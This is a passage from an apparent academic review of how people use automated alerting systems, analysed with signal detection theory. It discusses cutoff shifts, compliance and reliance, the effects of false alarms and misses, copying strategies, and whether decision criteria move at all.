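When researchers compare people's cutoffs with the optimal ones, they usually find that people shift their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough. The main exception is a useless or nearly useless system, which people tend to follow too much.

### Responding to useless warnings

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer had students do a visual detection task that resembled running a production process, with the help of a two-state warning. Meyer varied the warning's validity and how close it was to the display the students were judging. The students partly adjusted their responses to the warning's validity, but they kept responding to non-valid warnings throughout the experiment, even though their performance improved with practice.

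A non-valid warning appears equally often on signals and on noise, so the optimal gap is zero. Any other gap lowers accuracy, though not by much. If half the parts are defective, an inspector with a d' of 1 is right 69% of the time alone, and 67% of the time with a non-valid warning light and a gap of 1 around the midpoint.

Students found the useless warnings particularly hard to ignore when Meyer integrated them with the information the students were judging. At least part of this response therefore seems to depend on how people read a display rather than on what they think of the warning, so it would be odd to call it trust.

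Maltz and Meyer (2001), in *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task*, got a different result. Their participants saw a green or red cue, then a number that flashed up briefly to show a temperature, and decided whether to continue production or halt it. Producing when the system was intact earned a reward, and producing at a dangerous temperature brought a heavy penalty. People tended to ignore cues of little or no validity and to rely only on highly valid ones. (Meyer and Kuchar later summarised both experiments as showing a continued response to useless warnings, which fits Meyer's better.)

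Maltz and Meyer also found that the mere presence of cues changed people's general tendency to take risks. If such a change moves both cutoffs equally, the gap between them stays the same. If someone ignores the colour but their cutoff falls equally under both colours, comparing it with their unaided baseline would make them appear to show compliance and an equal amount of negative reliance.

### Half the distance with a good system

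The clearest figures for a good system come from Bartlett and McCarley's three 2017 experiments, with 113 participants. People pretended to be geologists and sorted images of blue and orange dots by the dominant colour, which made up only about 52% of the image. The system had a d' of 3 and was right on 93% of trials. Bartlett and McCarley told participants the 93% figure, gave them 50 practice trials with the system, and showed them after every trial whether they were right.

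With orange as the signal, the average cutoff was −0.54 after the system answered "orange" and 0.60 after it answered "blue". The optimal cutoffs were −1.19 and 1.19. The gap between people's two cutoffs was therefore 1.14, a little under half the optimal gap of 2.38.

Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the system. The system alone was right 93% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. An ideal user with their average ability would have reached about 95%.

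The small average shift accounts for only part of that loss. Someone with a d' of 2.2, roughly the participants' average, who always used the two average cutoffs would be right just over 93% of the time. The rest of the loss may come from people whose cutoffs were much worse than average, from cutoffs that varied between trials, or from people using the system in some way other than shifting their cutoff.

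Small changes to the experiment made little difference. In two of the three experiments, the system also showed how strong its evidence was, but participants did no better than when it only said "orange" or "blue". Performance also did not credibly improve when participants gained five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) describes further experiments that presented the system's judgments as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions. Performance remained highly inefficient in every format. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports even worse performance in that more realistic task.

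Older experiments reviewed by Meyer and Kuchar mostly agree. In a 1974 study by Ingleby, people listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue, and they shifted their cutoff in response to the cue clearly less than they should have. The one exception was when the cue was highly valid. People then seemed to stop attending closely to the sound and gave the cue more weight, even though listening alone was still more accurate than the cue.

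### Better systems and harder tasks

People don't seem to shift their cutoffs by a constant fraction of the right distance, because they use a system less efficiently as it gets more reliable. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) gave people the dot task with a system that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% systems improved people's performance. Yet people's use of the 60% system was close to optimal, and use became highly inefficient as reliability rose.

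The best way to use an alerting system that is barely better than chance is to nearly ignore it, so someone who ignores every system will use that one almost optimally.

Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett, Wickens and McCarley extended this work in *Leaving money on the table*, which appeared online in November 2025 and in print in June 2026. Their 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic system. The researchers varied the system's reliability and the task's difficulty between participants, so each person met only one combination. They predicted that people would use the system less efficiently when it was more reliable or when the task was harder.

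The results supported both predictions. People using the system performed below the optimal level throughout, and furthest below it when the system was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as substantial. They conclude that people fail to rely more on the system when it is better or the task is harder.

When the task gets harder, the person's d' falls and the optimal gap widens, so someone who keeps the same cutoffs ends up further from the optimum.

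The formulas in the study's *Online Supplement 1* can be used to calculate how much this reduces accuracy. Suppose a person always uses cutoffs of −0.57 and 0.57, the average distance in the 2017 experiments. The table gives the percentage of right answers when half the cases are signals and the system's own threshold is at the midpoint. These are calculated values, not the participants' scores.

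| Person's d' | System's accuracy | Person alone | With fixed cutoffs | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 84.1% | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 85% | 84.1% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 96% | 84.1% | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| 1 | 60% | 69.1% | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| 1 | 85% | 69.1% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 96% | 69.1% | 84.2% | 96.0% |

In the bottom row, where the task is hard and the system excellent, the fixed cutoffs lower accuracy by almost 12 percentage points. A person using them makes about four times as many errors as the ideal user, who does little more than copy the system. With the easier task and the same system, the same cutoffs lower accuracy by 3.5 points.

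Real people adjust to some degree, as Meyer's students did, so the table is not a model of how the 127 participants behaved. It does show that adjusting too little is enough to produce the whole pattern, including giving too much weight to poor systems. In the top row, the fixed gap of 1.14 is almost three times the optimal gap of 0.41, and the person would be slightly better off without the system.

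The top row also helps reconcile Meyer's result with the 2020 result. With a 60% system, a gap that is far too large lowers performance by only 1.4 percentage points. Near-optimal performance with a poor system is therefore weak evidence that people set the right cutoffs for it, because almost any modest gap would perform nearly as well.

### Overrating one's own judgment

People who overestimate their own d' will shift their cutoff too little, because they think their own evidence is stronger than it is. This fits the finding about difficulty if people don't notice how much worse they do on harder tasks.

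But participants would have had to overestimate their own ability enormously to produce the 2017 results. Cutoffs of about 0.57 either side of the midpoint are ideal with that system for someone with a d' of 4.6, who would be right 99% of the time alone. On unaided trials, the participants got feedback every time and were wrong about one time in six. They may well have overestimated their ability, but hardly by that much.

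### Caution about moving the cutoff at all

Even without an alerting system, people move their cutoff less than they should when signals become more common or the payoffs change. This tendency is called "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar cite evidence of it from laboratory tasks, industrial inspection and the reading of dental X-rays.

Healy and Kubovy (1981), in *Probability matching and the formation of conservative decision rules*, examined this insufficient shift alongside probability matching, which means giving each answer about as often as it is correct. Matching could shrink the gap between the red and green cutoffs by more than half, even for an inspector who knows exactly how often the light is right. Under a red light from the better system in the inspection task, 82% of the parts are defective. An ideal inspector with a d' of 1 rejects 98% of the parts under red. An inspector who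 matches rejects only 82%, which requires a cutoff of about −0.7 instead of −1.95. Matching under green gives a cutoff of about 1, so the gap is 1.7 instead of 3.9.

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured conservatism in a task with no alerting system. Their 319 participants judged which of two squares contained more dots. Before some trials, participants read that one side was three times as likely to be correct. Their median cutoffs were 0.58 and −0.55, depending on the side, while the median optimal cutoffs were 0.76 and −0.79. On other trials, one side was worth three points instead of one. This should have moved the cutoffs about equally far, but they moved only to 0.19 and −0.23.

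People shifted their cutoff about 73% as far as they should have for a difference in probability, and about 31% as far as they should have for a difference in reward. Overrating their own eyesight cannot explain this contrast, because it would shrink both shifts by the same proportion.

In the probability condition, Zheng and colleagues told people that the odds were three to one, but the favoured side was correct on only 66% of trials, or about two to one. Measured against the true odds, the best cutoffs were roughly 0.46 and −0.48, and people moved slightly too far. They received no feedback that could have revealed the true odds, so the stated odds are the fairer standard. An experimenter who knows a system's true accuracy but not what users believe about it could mistake too little adjustment for too much.

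*Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (Norton, Acerbi and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for this caution. People sorted tilted ellipses into two categories, and the share of each category changed abruptly, without warning, every 80 to 120 trials. In one version, participants set their cutoff explicitly on every trial by rotating a line. In one of the best-fitting models, people average the categories they have seen recently, then pull the result towards equal odds. A more flexible model, in which people reason from mistaken beliefs about when the shares changed, also fitted well. A permanent pull towards equal odds would make a reliable alarm seem less informative than it is, just as it makes a common event seem less common.

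### Slow adjustment

Cutoffs can also lag behind a change in conditions. In *The Dynamics of Experimentally Induced Criterion Shifts* (2005), Brown and Steyvers had people decide whether strings of letters were English words. In their first experiment, each non-word was a real word with either one or three letters altered, and those with three altered were much easier to reject. Once in each block of 100 trials, at an unpredictable point, the non-words switched from one kind to the other, which called for a different cutoff. Across four experiments, people took about 14 trials on average to change their cutoff.

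A contingent-cutoff strategy requires people to change their cutoff from one trial to the next, because an alert can appear on one trial and not on the next. Zheng and colleagues mixed their three kinds of probability message at random within each block, and people's cutoffs still differed according to the message. Cutoffs took longer to move in Brown and Steyvers's study, but their participants had to notice for themselves that something had changed, which people don't have to do when they get an alert.

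Slow adjustment is more likely to matter while people are learning how far to shift their cutoff. With a new system, a 14-trial delay would take up over a quarter of a 50-trial block. The 50 practice trials in the 2017 experiments should have covered most of a delay that long, but people still shifted less than half as far as they should have.

### Which of these is distrust?

Lee and See's definition of trust concerns what a person expects from the system. A small shift reflects low trust if the person thinks the system is less accurate than it is, or is unwilling to depend on it despite knowing its accuracy. The 2017 participants behaved, on average, like ideal users who believed the system was right 78% of the time instead of 93%. If they did believe that, despite the instructions and the feedback, they trusted it too little.

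People can shift their cutoff too little even when they trust the system enough. They may overrate their own ability to spot problems, or they may show general conservatism, which appears even where there is no system. They may also know that a new system is good but be slow to move their cutoff. If they are slow because they have not yet learned that the system is good, however, they do have too little trust in it for the moment.

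To separate distrust from conservatism, researchers could give the same people a system's answers on some trials and plain statements of the same odds on others. If people fell further short of the proper shift with the system, the extra shortfall would be more likely to reflect distrust. Existing figures are consistent with such a difference, since people shifted their cutoff about 73% of the proper distance for stated odds and 48% for the 93% system. But these figures come from different people doing different tasks, and the proper shift was also larger with the system, which may make it harder to complete even for people who trust the system.

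## Compliance and reliance measured separately

Compliance and reliance add up to the cutoff gap, but in theory each depends on its own predictive value. When half the cases are signals and both kinds of error cost the same, the best unaided cutoff is at the midpoint, and the ideal shifts away from it are:

ideal compliance = ln[PPV / (1 − PPV)] / d'_H

ideal reliance = ln[NPV / (1 − NPV)] / d'_H

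The NPV doesn't appear in the first formula, and the PPV doesn't appear in the second. An inspector who learns that many red lights are false should therefore respond less strongly to red but just as strongly as before to green.

### Four systems, one changed value at a time

Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. They reported the experiment in a 2012 conference paper and a longer 2014 analysis, so these count as one piece of evidence.

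In this experiment, 60 students searched blurred grids for the digit 3, with an unaided block before each of the two aided blocks. They gained 10 points for each right answer and lost 10 for each wrong one. A red or green cue appeared two seconds before the image, and students received feedback after every answer.

There were four systems, with 15 students using each. In each system, one predictive value was .90 and the other was .75 or .95. The table shows the ideal shifts for someone with a d' of 1.3, about the students' average in the second unaided block.

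| PPV | NPV | Ideal compliance | Ideal reliance | Ideal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .75 | .90 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| .90 | .75 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| .95 | .90 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| .90 | .95 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

A gap of 2.5 is ideal both for a system with many false alarms, where it should come mostly from reliance, and for one with many misses, where it should come mostly from compliance.

The researchers compared compliance between the two groups whose systems differed only in NPV, and reliance between the two groups whose systems differed only in PPV. Neither comparison should show a difference if compliance depends only on PPV and reliance only on NPV.

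Compliance was above zero in both NPV groups, and the NPV made no significant difference to it. Reliance, however, depended on the PPV (F(1,28) = 8.50, p = .007 in the longer analysis). Students relied on the green cue when the PPV was .95, but when it was .75 their reliance was not significantly different from zero, even though the green cue was still right 90% of the time. Calculated from the published statistics, the difference in reliance between the two PPV groups was about 0.6 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.05). An ideal user would have relied on the green cue equally in both groups.

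The students would have performed better if they had copied the system. When one predictive value was .75, the system's d' was 1.93, but the students using it reached only about 1.5 in both aided blocks, hardly better than the 1.4 they managed alone after practice. When one value was .95, the system's d' was 3.03, and the students reached 2.08 in the first aided block and 2.33 in the second.

The evidence that compliance does not depend on the NPV is weaker than the evidence that reliance depends on the PPV. With 15 people in each group, a comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least slightly larger than one standard deviation between people. The researchers say their sample is too small to rule out an effect of the NPV on compliance. The cutoffs are also estimated from very few trials of some types. With a PPV of .75 and an NPV of .90,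 only about four of the 100 trials in a block would have shown a green cue with the target present.

The researchers also conclude that people reduce both compliance and reliance as the PPV falls. But they report no comparison of compliance between the two PPV groups, so their published results support only the conclusion about reliance.

### Cutoffs, response times and confidence

The students' response times and confidence ratings offer a check on the cutoffs. If a cue makes a decision easier, people should answer faster than they do alone, and perhaps feel more confident. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how much faster students answered than in the unaided block. They used only correct answers and, in the aided blocks, only trials on which the cue was also right. They also calculated both measures from the rise in students' confidence ratings on a seven-point scale.

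| Measure | Compliance from first to second aided block | Effect of PPV on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs | Rose | Higher reliance at PPV .95 |
| Response times | Fell from 0.52 to 0.29 | Higher reliance at PPV .95 |
| Confidence | Fell from 0.46 to about 0 | None; no reliance overall |

Cutoffs and response times both show that reliance was lower when the PPV was low, but they are less consistent on whether it disappeared. The researchers write that there was practically no reliance in response times at a PPV of .75, but they report a value of 0.42 with a standard error of 0.16. That is more than two and a half standard errors above zero and larger than the compliance they report for the second aided block. Reliance in response times was 0.94 at a PPV of .95, so by this measure the lower PPV roughly halved reliance instead of eliminating it.

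The two measures of compliance moved in opposite directions, although the longer analysis states in its discussion that compliance increased over time in both. The increase in cutoffs is also uncertain, since the 2012 paper found no significant change between blocks in the same experiment. The fall in response times may have little to do with the cue, because a red cue would have saved students less time if practice had made them faster at the task.

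Confidence shows a different pattern from both compliance and reliance, and the researchers suggest that it may not be a suitable measure of either. It may measure something else. A student who goes along with a green cue after failing to make out the image has relied on the system, but may feel no surer than when answering alone. That would be a reason to keep confidence separate from reliance, and not to assume that people whose cutoff shifts also feel trust.

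### Do false alarms do more damage than misses?

Earlier work had also suggested that false alarms weaken both compliance and reliance, while misses weaken only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Eight worked without an alarm, and the others had one that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. In the 80 scored trials, the false-alarm-prone system sounded for all 40 failures and on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The miss-prone system gave no false alarms but sounded for only eight of the 40 failures.

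These researchers measured compliance by how fast people responded to true alarms. People took 0.41 seconds to respond with the perfect system, 0.37 with the miss-prone system and 1.69 with the false-alarm-prone system. False alarms therefore greatly reduced compliance, but misses did not.

The experiment measured reliance by how well people tracked a target while the alarm was silent, because someone who relies on silence can stop watching the gauge and concentrate on tracking. Tracking was significantly worse with the false-alarm-prone system than with the perfect one, even though silence was equally trustworthy with both. False alarms affected where people looked much more than their final answers. When the alarm correctly stayed silent, people agreed with it 92% of the time with the false-alarm-prone system and 93% of the time with the perfect one.

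Watching the gauge during silence can also be a sensible way to prepare for the next alarm. The false-alarm-prone system sounded on nine trials out of ten, and almost half of its alarms were false, so people had good reason to check each one against the gauge. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that people were slower to decide after an alarm, not faster. Whatever the reason, their measure of reliance tracks attention to the gauge, which people can increase without changing the cutoff they apply to it.

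*Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009) found a more symmetrical pattern when people searched aerial photographs for weapons. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. If that is the true pattern, an experiment with 15 people per group may have been too small to detect the effect of NPV on compliance.

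Other experiments found no such crossover. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), 88 people did a flight task with a signalling system. False alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses affected reliance but not compliance. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) used a simulated baggage screening task to try to replicate the finding that false alarms do more harm than misses. People reported targets faster with a miss-prone aid, but neither kind of error was generally worse for speed or accuracy.

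*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant, which also showed no obvious crossover. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether the alarm was right. In the three groups where the NPV was .86 or higher, they almost always accepted a green light, even in the group where 90% of the alarms were false.

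That result is weaker evidence against the asymmetry than it looks. Manzey and colleagues changed the predictive values by changing how common faults were, so the groups with the most false alarms also had the most reliable green lights. The better NPV could have offset any harm that false alarms did to reliance. Participants in the first experiment also had no evidence of their own about each case, so they could only follow the light or go against it and had no cutoff to shift.

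### Salience and the fear of missing something

Rice and McCarley suggested in 2011 that false alarms do more damage than misses because people notice them more. A siren with no fire is obvious, while a fire that sets off no siren may go undetected. People might then judge the whole system mainly by its false alarms.

This account fits alarms that are silent most of the time, but it fits the digit experiment poorly. Wiczorek and colleagues showed students a red or green cue on every trial and told them after each answer whether they were right, so the system's misses were as visible as its false alarms. The researchers note that people might still pay closer attention to red cues and remember false alarms better, but they did not measure attention or memory.

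*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives another reason to think that the visibility of errors matters. Most studies that found false alarms more harmful than misses used difficult detection tasks, in which people may not notice every miss. When Madhavan and colleagues compared easy misses with easy false alarms in 2006, both had similar effects on trust. This supports visibility as an explanation for some of the earlier results, but the digit experiment remains unexplained.

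The alternative is that people are more afraid of missing a signal than of reporting one that isn't there. The 2012 paper gives the answer buttons as "threat" and "no threat", which might encourage such a fear even though both errors cost 10 points. (The 2014 account has "target" and "no target".)

However, a general fear of misses cannot explain the result by itself, because it would lower a student's cutoff both in the unaided blocks and under a green cue, and reliance is the difference between the two cutoffs. The fear would have to be specific to accepting a green cue and being wrong. Wiczorek and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that reliance is fragile and any failure of the system, including a false alarm, is enough to make people stop relying on it.

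As support, they cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which reliance was disproportionately sensitive to misses. Reliance fell by about 25% when the NPV dropped from .98 to .93, whereas compliance fell by a similar amount only when the PPV dropped from .9 to .7. But both drops reduce the odds that the light is right by a little under a factor of four, from 49 to about 13 for a green light and from 9 to about 2.3 for a red one. Under signal detection theory, ln(β) should therefore change by nearly the same amount for both, so the figures don't show that reliance is more fragile.

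In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer tested the fear of misses more directly. They gave 72 students the blurred digits again. They told half that the task was cancer screening with an alarm system, and the other half that it was sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. Students could give up 2 points to look at an image again before answering.

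Students with a false-alarm-prone system often re-checked after both kinds of cue in the cancer version, but much less in the tissue version. Students with a neutral system, whose PPV and NPV were both .8, re-checked more after "no target" cues than after "target" cues, which is consistent with a fear of misses.

But that last difference also appeared in the tissue version, where neither answer was supposed to be more dangerous. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that looking for a 3 still felt like looking for a target in that version. Their claim that the asymmetry appears only under high risk also lacks direct statistical support, because the three-way interaction between the description, the system and the type of cue was not significant. With only 12 students in each combination of description and system, the test had little power to detect an interaction. Wiczorek and Meyer favour fear of misses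 as an explanation but consider the question open.

Manzey and colleagues found clearer signs of this fear in their second experiment, which let participants check the alarms. When 90% of alarms were correct, participants accepted many of them unchecked. When 90% were false, they checked nearly all of them, although ignoring these alarms carried the same 10% risk of error and the same penalty as accepting the mostly correct ones. The fear of misses kept people responding to bad alarms, so it may help explain both why compliance survives so well and why reliance doesn't.

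### One trust or two?

If trust alone determined both compliance and reliance, and each increased with trust, no system could produce more compliance than another but less reliance. The 2009 weapon-search study found this kind of reversal, since false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Rice and Hunt, 2009) compared four models in a similar task, in which people looked for enemy targets, and concluded that only a model with several processes could explain people's behaviour.

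The digit experiment is less decisive. An effect of PPV on reliance is compatible with a single kind of trust that falls with every false alarm. The absence of an effect of NPV on compliance counts against a single kind of trust, but Dixon and colleagues warn about a similar result of their own that one such dissociation cannot rule out a single process. Compliance might be less sensitive to trust than reliance is. Checking for a reversal would require measures of both compliance and reliance for the same system, but Wiczorek and colleagues published compliance only for the NPV groups and reliance only for the PPV groups.

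Describing behaviour therefore takes two numbers, but that doesn't mean people have two kinds of trust. An ideal user has one consistent set of beliefs about the system, including its hit rate and false alarm rate, and those beliefs produce a separate cutoff shift for each light. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a 2016 review, notes that the terms compliance and reliance are defined by observable behaviour and are not meant to imply that trust causes it.

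Chancey and Handley asked people about their trust and observed what they did. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Trust accounted statistically for part of the link between false alarms and compliance, but the evidence favoured trust having no such role in the link between misses and reliance. They conclude that the two responses do not reflect two types of trust. On their results, a large shift under a red light is better evidence of trust than an equally large shift under a green one, although both contribute equally to the cutoff gap.

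## Whether a moving cutoff produces the shift

The formula for c turns any pair of hit and false alarm rates into a cutoff, however the person arrived at the answers. Bartlett and McCarley point out that the estimated cutoff will be lower with an alert than without one under any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the system. A gap between the two estimates therefore shows that the system influenced the answers, but not that the person had two cutoffs.

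### Copying the light half the time

Take an inspector with a d' of 1 who keeps a single cutoff at the midpoint. On a random half of the parts they ignore the length and press the button that matches the light. On the other half they ignore the light and judge the length, rejecting 69% of defective parts and 31% of intact ones. This is a deference strategy. Copying a red light always means rejecting, so the rates under red are:

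hit rate = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 0.85

false alarm rate = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.31 ≈ 0.65

Copying a green light always means accepting, so the rates under green are about 0.35 and 0.15. The usual formula gives cutoffs of −0.7 and 0.7, an apparent gap of 1.4, even though the inspector used the same cutoff throughout.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of copying.

| Share of parts on which the inspector copies the light | Apparent gap | d' within each colour |
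|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| One quarter | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| One half | 1.4 | 0.62 |
| Two thirds | 2.0 | 0.53 |
| Three quarters | 2.4 | 0.48 |

An inspector who copies the light on two thirds of the parts has a gap of 2, the same as Douer and Meyer's participants with a d' of 1 showed with the better system. The calculation does not use the system's accuracy, so an inspector who copied a useless light half the time would still have a gap of 1.4.

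The last column can reveal copying. Moving a cutoff does not change d', so d' should stay at 1 within each colour. Copying lowers d' because the copied answers under a red light are all "Reject", whatever the part looks like.

This sign is hard to read for one person. If the inspector judges 500 parts with the better system, the d' averaged over the two colours has a standard error of about 0.18, so a fall from 1 to 0.62 is only about two standard errors. Researchers also need to know the person's unaided d'. And d' can fall for other reasons, such as the inspector looking less carefully when a light is there to help, or the cutoff under each colour varying from part to part.

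The two strategies also differ in accuracy. With the better system, an inspector who copies the light half the time is right on 78% of parts. One who moves the cutoff by 1.4 is right on 83%, because they overrule the light when the length gives strong evidence against it. The copier is just as likely to overrule it when the evidence is weak.

### Seven strategies compared with real performance

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance in the 2017 dot experiments with what seven strategies would achieve. They calculated the aided d' each strategy would give, using each participant's unaided d' and the system's d' of 3. The table shows how far each prediction was from the observed d', with the three experiments combined.

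| Strategy | How the person reaches an answer | Predicted minus observed d' |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages their own evidence with the system's, giving more weight to the better detector | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages the two with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Ideal contingent cutoffs | Uses the best cutoff for each of the system's answers | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "noise" only if both they and the system judge it to be noise | +0.46 |
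| Best decides | Leaves every case to whichever of the two is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Copies the system on 93% of trials, matching its accuracy | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements with the system at random | −0.27 |

People can use the two weighting strategies only when the system shows how strong its evidence is, as it did in two of the three experiments. The coin flip strategy is the same as copying the system on half of all trials, since copying changes nothing when the person and the system already agree.

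Performance was closest to probability matching and coin flipping, the two least efficient strategies. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports later experiments, also with a 93% accurate system, in which performance was closest to coin flipping.

Participants reached roughly the d' that probability matching predicts, but their cutoffs were far from its predictions. The estimated cutoffs for someone who copied the system on 93% of trials would be about 1.4 further from the midpoint, on each side, than the participants' were. The coin flip came closer, but its predicted cutoffs were still about 0.2 too far out on each side.

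The averages can also be used to test other rates of copying. The gap calculated directly from each person's rates was between 1.26 and 1.33 in the three experiments, a little above the 1.14 from the fitted model. A typical participant who copied the system on about 40% of trials would have a gap of 1.3 but would be right only 88% of the time. Participants were right 90% of the time, which is between that 88% and the 93% expected from moving the cutoff alone. This is only weak evidence that people were both copying the system and moving their cutoffs, because the calculation treats everyone as an average person.

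### A tie between moving and copying

The seven strategies have no adjustable parameters, so Bartlett and McCarley also fitted models that do. In one, each person had their own cutoff, not necessarily the ideal one, for each of the system's answers. In another, each person copied the system at their own fixed rate. They compared the models on the deviance information criterion (DIC), which is lower for models that fit better and higher for models that are more complex. A DIC lower by 3 to 7 counts as considerable evidence for a model.

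| Model | DIC |
|---|---|
| Deference, with the spread of copying rates fixed | 2374 |
| Contingent cutoffs | 2375 |
| Deference, with the spread estimated | 2377 |
| Best decides | 2652 |
| No/no | 4120 |

The data rule out the bottom two models but cannot separate contingent cutoffs from deference.

Bartlett and McCarley tentatively prefer the contingent-cutoff model because they find it more plausible. The deference model fit the data only if people's copying rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as if people had no common tendency. The contingent-cutoff model described one consistent tendency, the same sluggish adjustment that people show without a system.

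The argument from plausibility is fairly weak, because people may really differ that much in how often they copy a system. The estimated spread was also at the limit of what the model appears to allow, since its copying rates could be evenly spread or clustered around one value, but not split into two groups. If some participants copied nearly always and others hardly ever, the model would probably have produced the same even spread.

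### Doing both

Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, again tested the contingent-cutoff model against deference, using numbers instead of dots. In two experiments, participants saw readings that varied randomly around one average for signals and another for noise, and judged whether signal or noise had produced them. The two averages were closer together for some groups, which made their task harder.

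The researchers fitted three models: contingent cutoffs, deference, and a mixture in which people choose at random between the two on every trial. The mixture model did best in the comparison. But it contains both of the other models as special cases, so it can always fit the data at least as closely as either. How much the result means therefore depends on how heavily the comparison penalises extra parameters. Still, the 2017 averages would lead one to expect a mixture, because people's accuracy was too low for contingent cutoffs alone and too high for deference alone.

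If the mixture is right, people are even more sluggish in moving their cutoffs than the usual estimate suggests, because part of the estimated shift comes from copying. Suppose an inspector with a d' of 1 uses cutoffs of −0.5 and 0.5, a true gap of 1, and also copies the light on a quarter of the parts. The estimated gap is then 1.5, while the estimated d' for each colour of light falls only to 0.86, so the copying would be hard to spot.

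In *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, Kneeland and Houpt (2021) had people judge lengths quickly with a reliable but imperfect aid. The pattern of response times suggested that people used only one source of information on each trial, stopping as soon as it gave them an answer. A separate analysis of their choices suggested that both the aid and the length mattered across the trials as a whole. Kneeland and Houpt conclude that people may alternate between the two, which is much closer to deference than to a moving cutoff. Performance incentives and early experience of the aid's failures did not change the pattern. But the task put people under time pressure, which probably encourages them to use only one source.

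*Automated decision aids* (2023) suggests that people's strategy depends on how accurate the aid is. Participants judged whether aircraft would come into conflict, using an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time. The researchers fitted an evidence accumulation model, in which people gather evidence for each possible answer until one total reaches a threshold. With the 75% aid, people mostly considered the advice while judging the aircraft themselves. With the 95% aid, the advice added directly to the evidence for an answer.

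A person's own evidence can still outweigh the advice, so this is not quite copying. When people correctly rejected wrong advice, they took longer than on matching trials without an aid, which suggests the advice had pulled them the other way. People who let the advice feed directly into their decisions also tended to report more trust in the aid. So trust may show partly in how people use a system, not only in how far their estimated cutoffs move apart.

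### Do cutoffs move at all?

This measure of trust assumes that people's decision cutoffs can move, with or without an alerting system. J. D. Balakrishnan challenged that assumption in a series of papers in 1998 and 1999. *Decision criteria do not shift* (Balakrishnan and MacDonald, 2008) restates his argument.

If defects are rare and an inspector therefore moves the cutoff well above the midpoint, the inspector will accept some parts whose length is more typical of a defective part than of an intact one. Of the accepted lengths, these are the closest to the cutoff, so the inspector should feel least sure about accepting these parts. An experimenter can check this by asking for confidence ratings. The share of defective parts that receive an unsure "Accept" should be larger than the share of intact parts that receive one.

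Balakrishnan's experiments found no sign that bias moved the cutoff. In one case, one kind of stimulus was nine times as common as the other, and people favoured the common answer so strongly that their accuracy was over 30 percentage points higher on the common stimuli than on the rare ones. Yet the ratio for their least confident "common" answers was about 0.98, which gives no sign that they chose the common answer when their evidence pointed the other way.

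A related problem concerns the curve of hit rates against false alarm rates across levels of confidence. If only the cutoff moves, changing the base rate or the payoffs should move people along the same curve, but Balakrishnan found that the curve changed shape. This result and the earlier one fit better with models in which people sample evidence over time until they have enough to answer.

Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, replied by reanalysing Balakrishnan's 1999 data, in which four people judged whether lines were short or long and rated their confidence. People should be able to deliberately control a measure of bias, so Kornbrot tested whether they could control each one. They could control every measure except omega, which Balakrishnan had proposed. On this evidence, the standard measures do respond when people have reason to favour one answer.

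That is a good defence of the measures, though it comes from only four people. It is a weaker defence of the moving cutoff, because a measure can vary with bias without showing how the bias arises. Balakrishnan and MacDonald similarly complain that Kornbrot never showed that any signal detection model could fit their own reported data.

Mueller and Weidemann offered such a model in 2008. The cutoff in their model moves, but it also varies randomly from trial to trial, and the boundaries between confidence ratings vary even more. As a result, an unsure "Accept" no longer reliably marks a length close to the cutoff, and the expected evidence of a moved cutoff can disappear. Balakrishnan and MacDonald objected that the same pattern appears when response times replace the confidence ratings. Weidemann and Mueller replied in *Decision noise may mask criterion shifts* (2008). They generated random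 response times that were slightly more variable for wrong answers, and these reproduced the main features of the response-time pattern too.

The simulation shows that Balakrishnan's results do not rule out moving cutoffs, and Weidemann and Mueller claim no more than that. But if cutoffs vary as much as their explanation requires, d' and β no longer cleanly separate a person's ability from their caution, and the cutoff gap depends on that separation.

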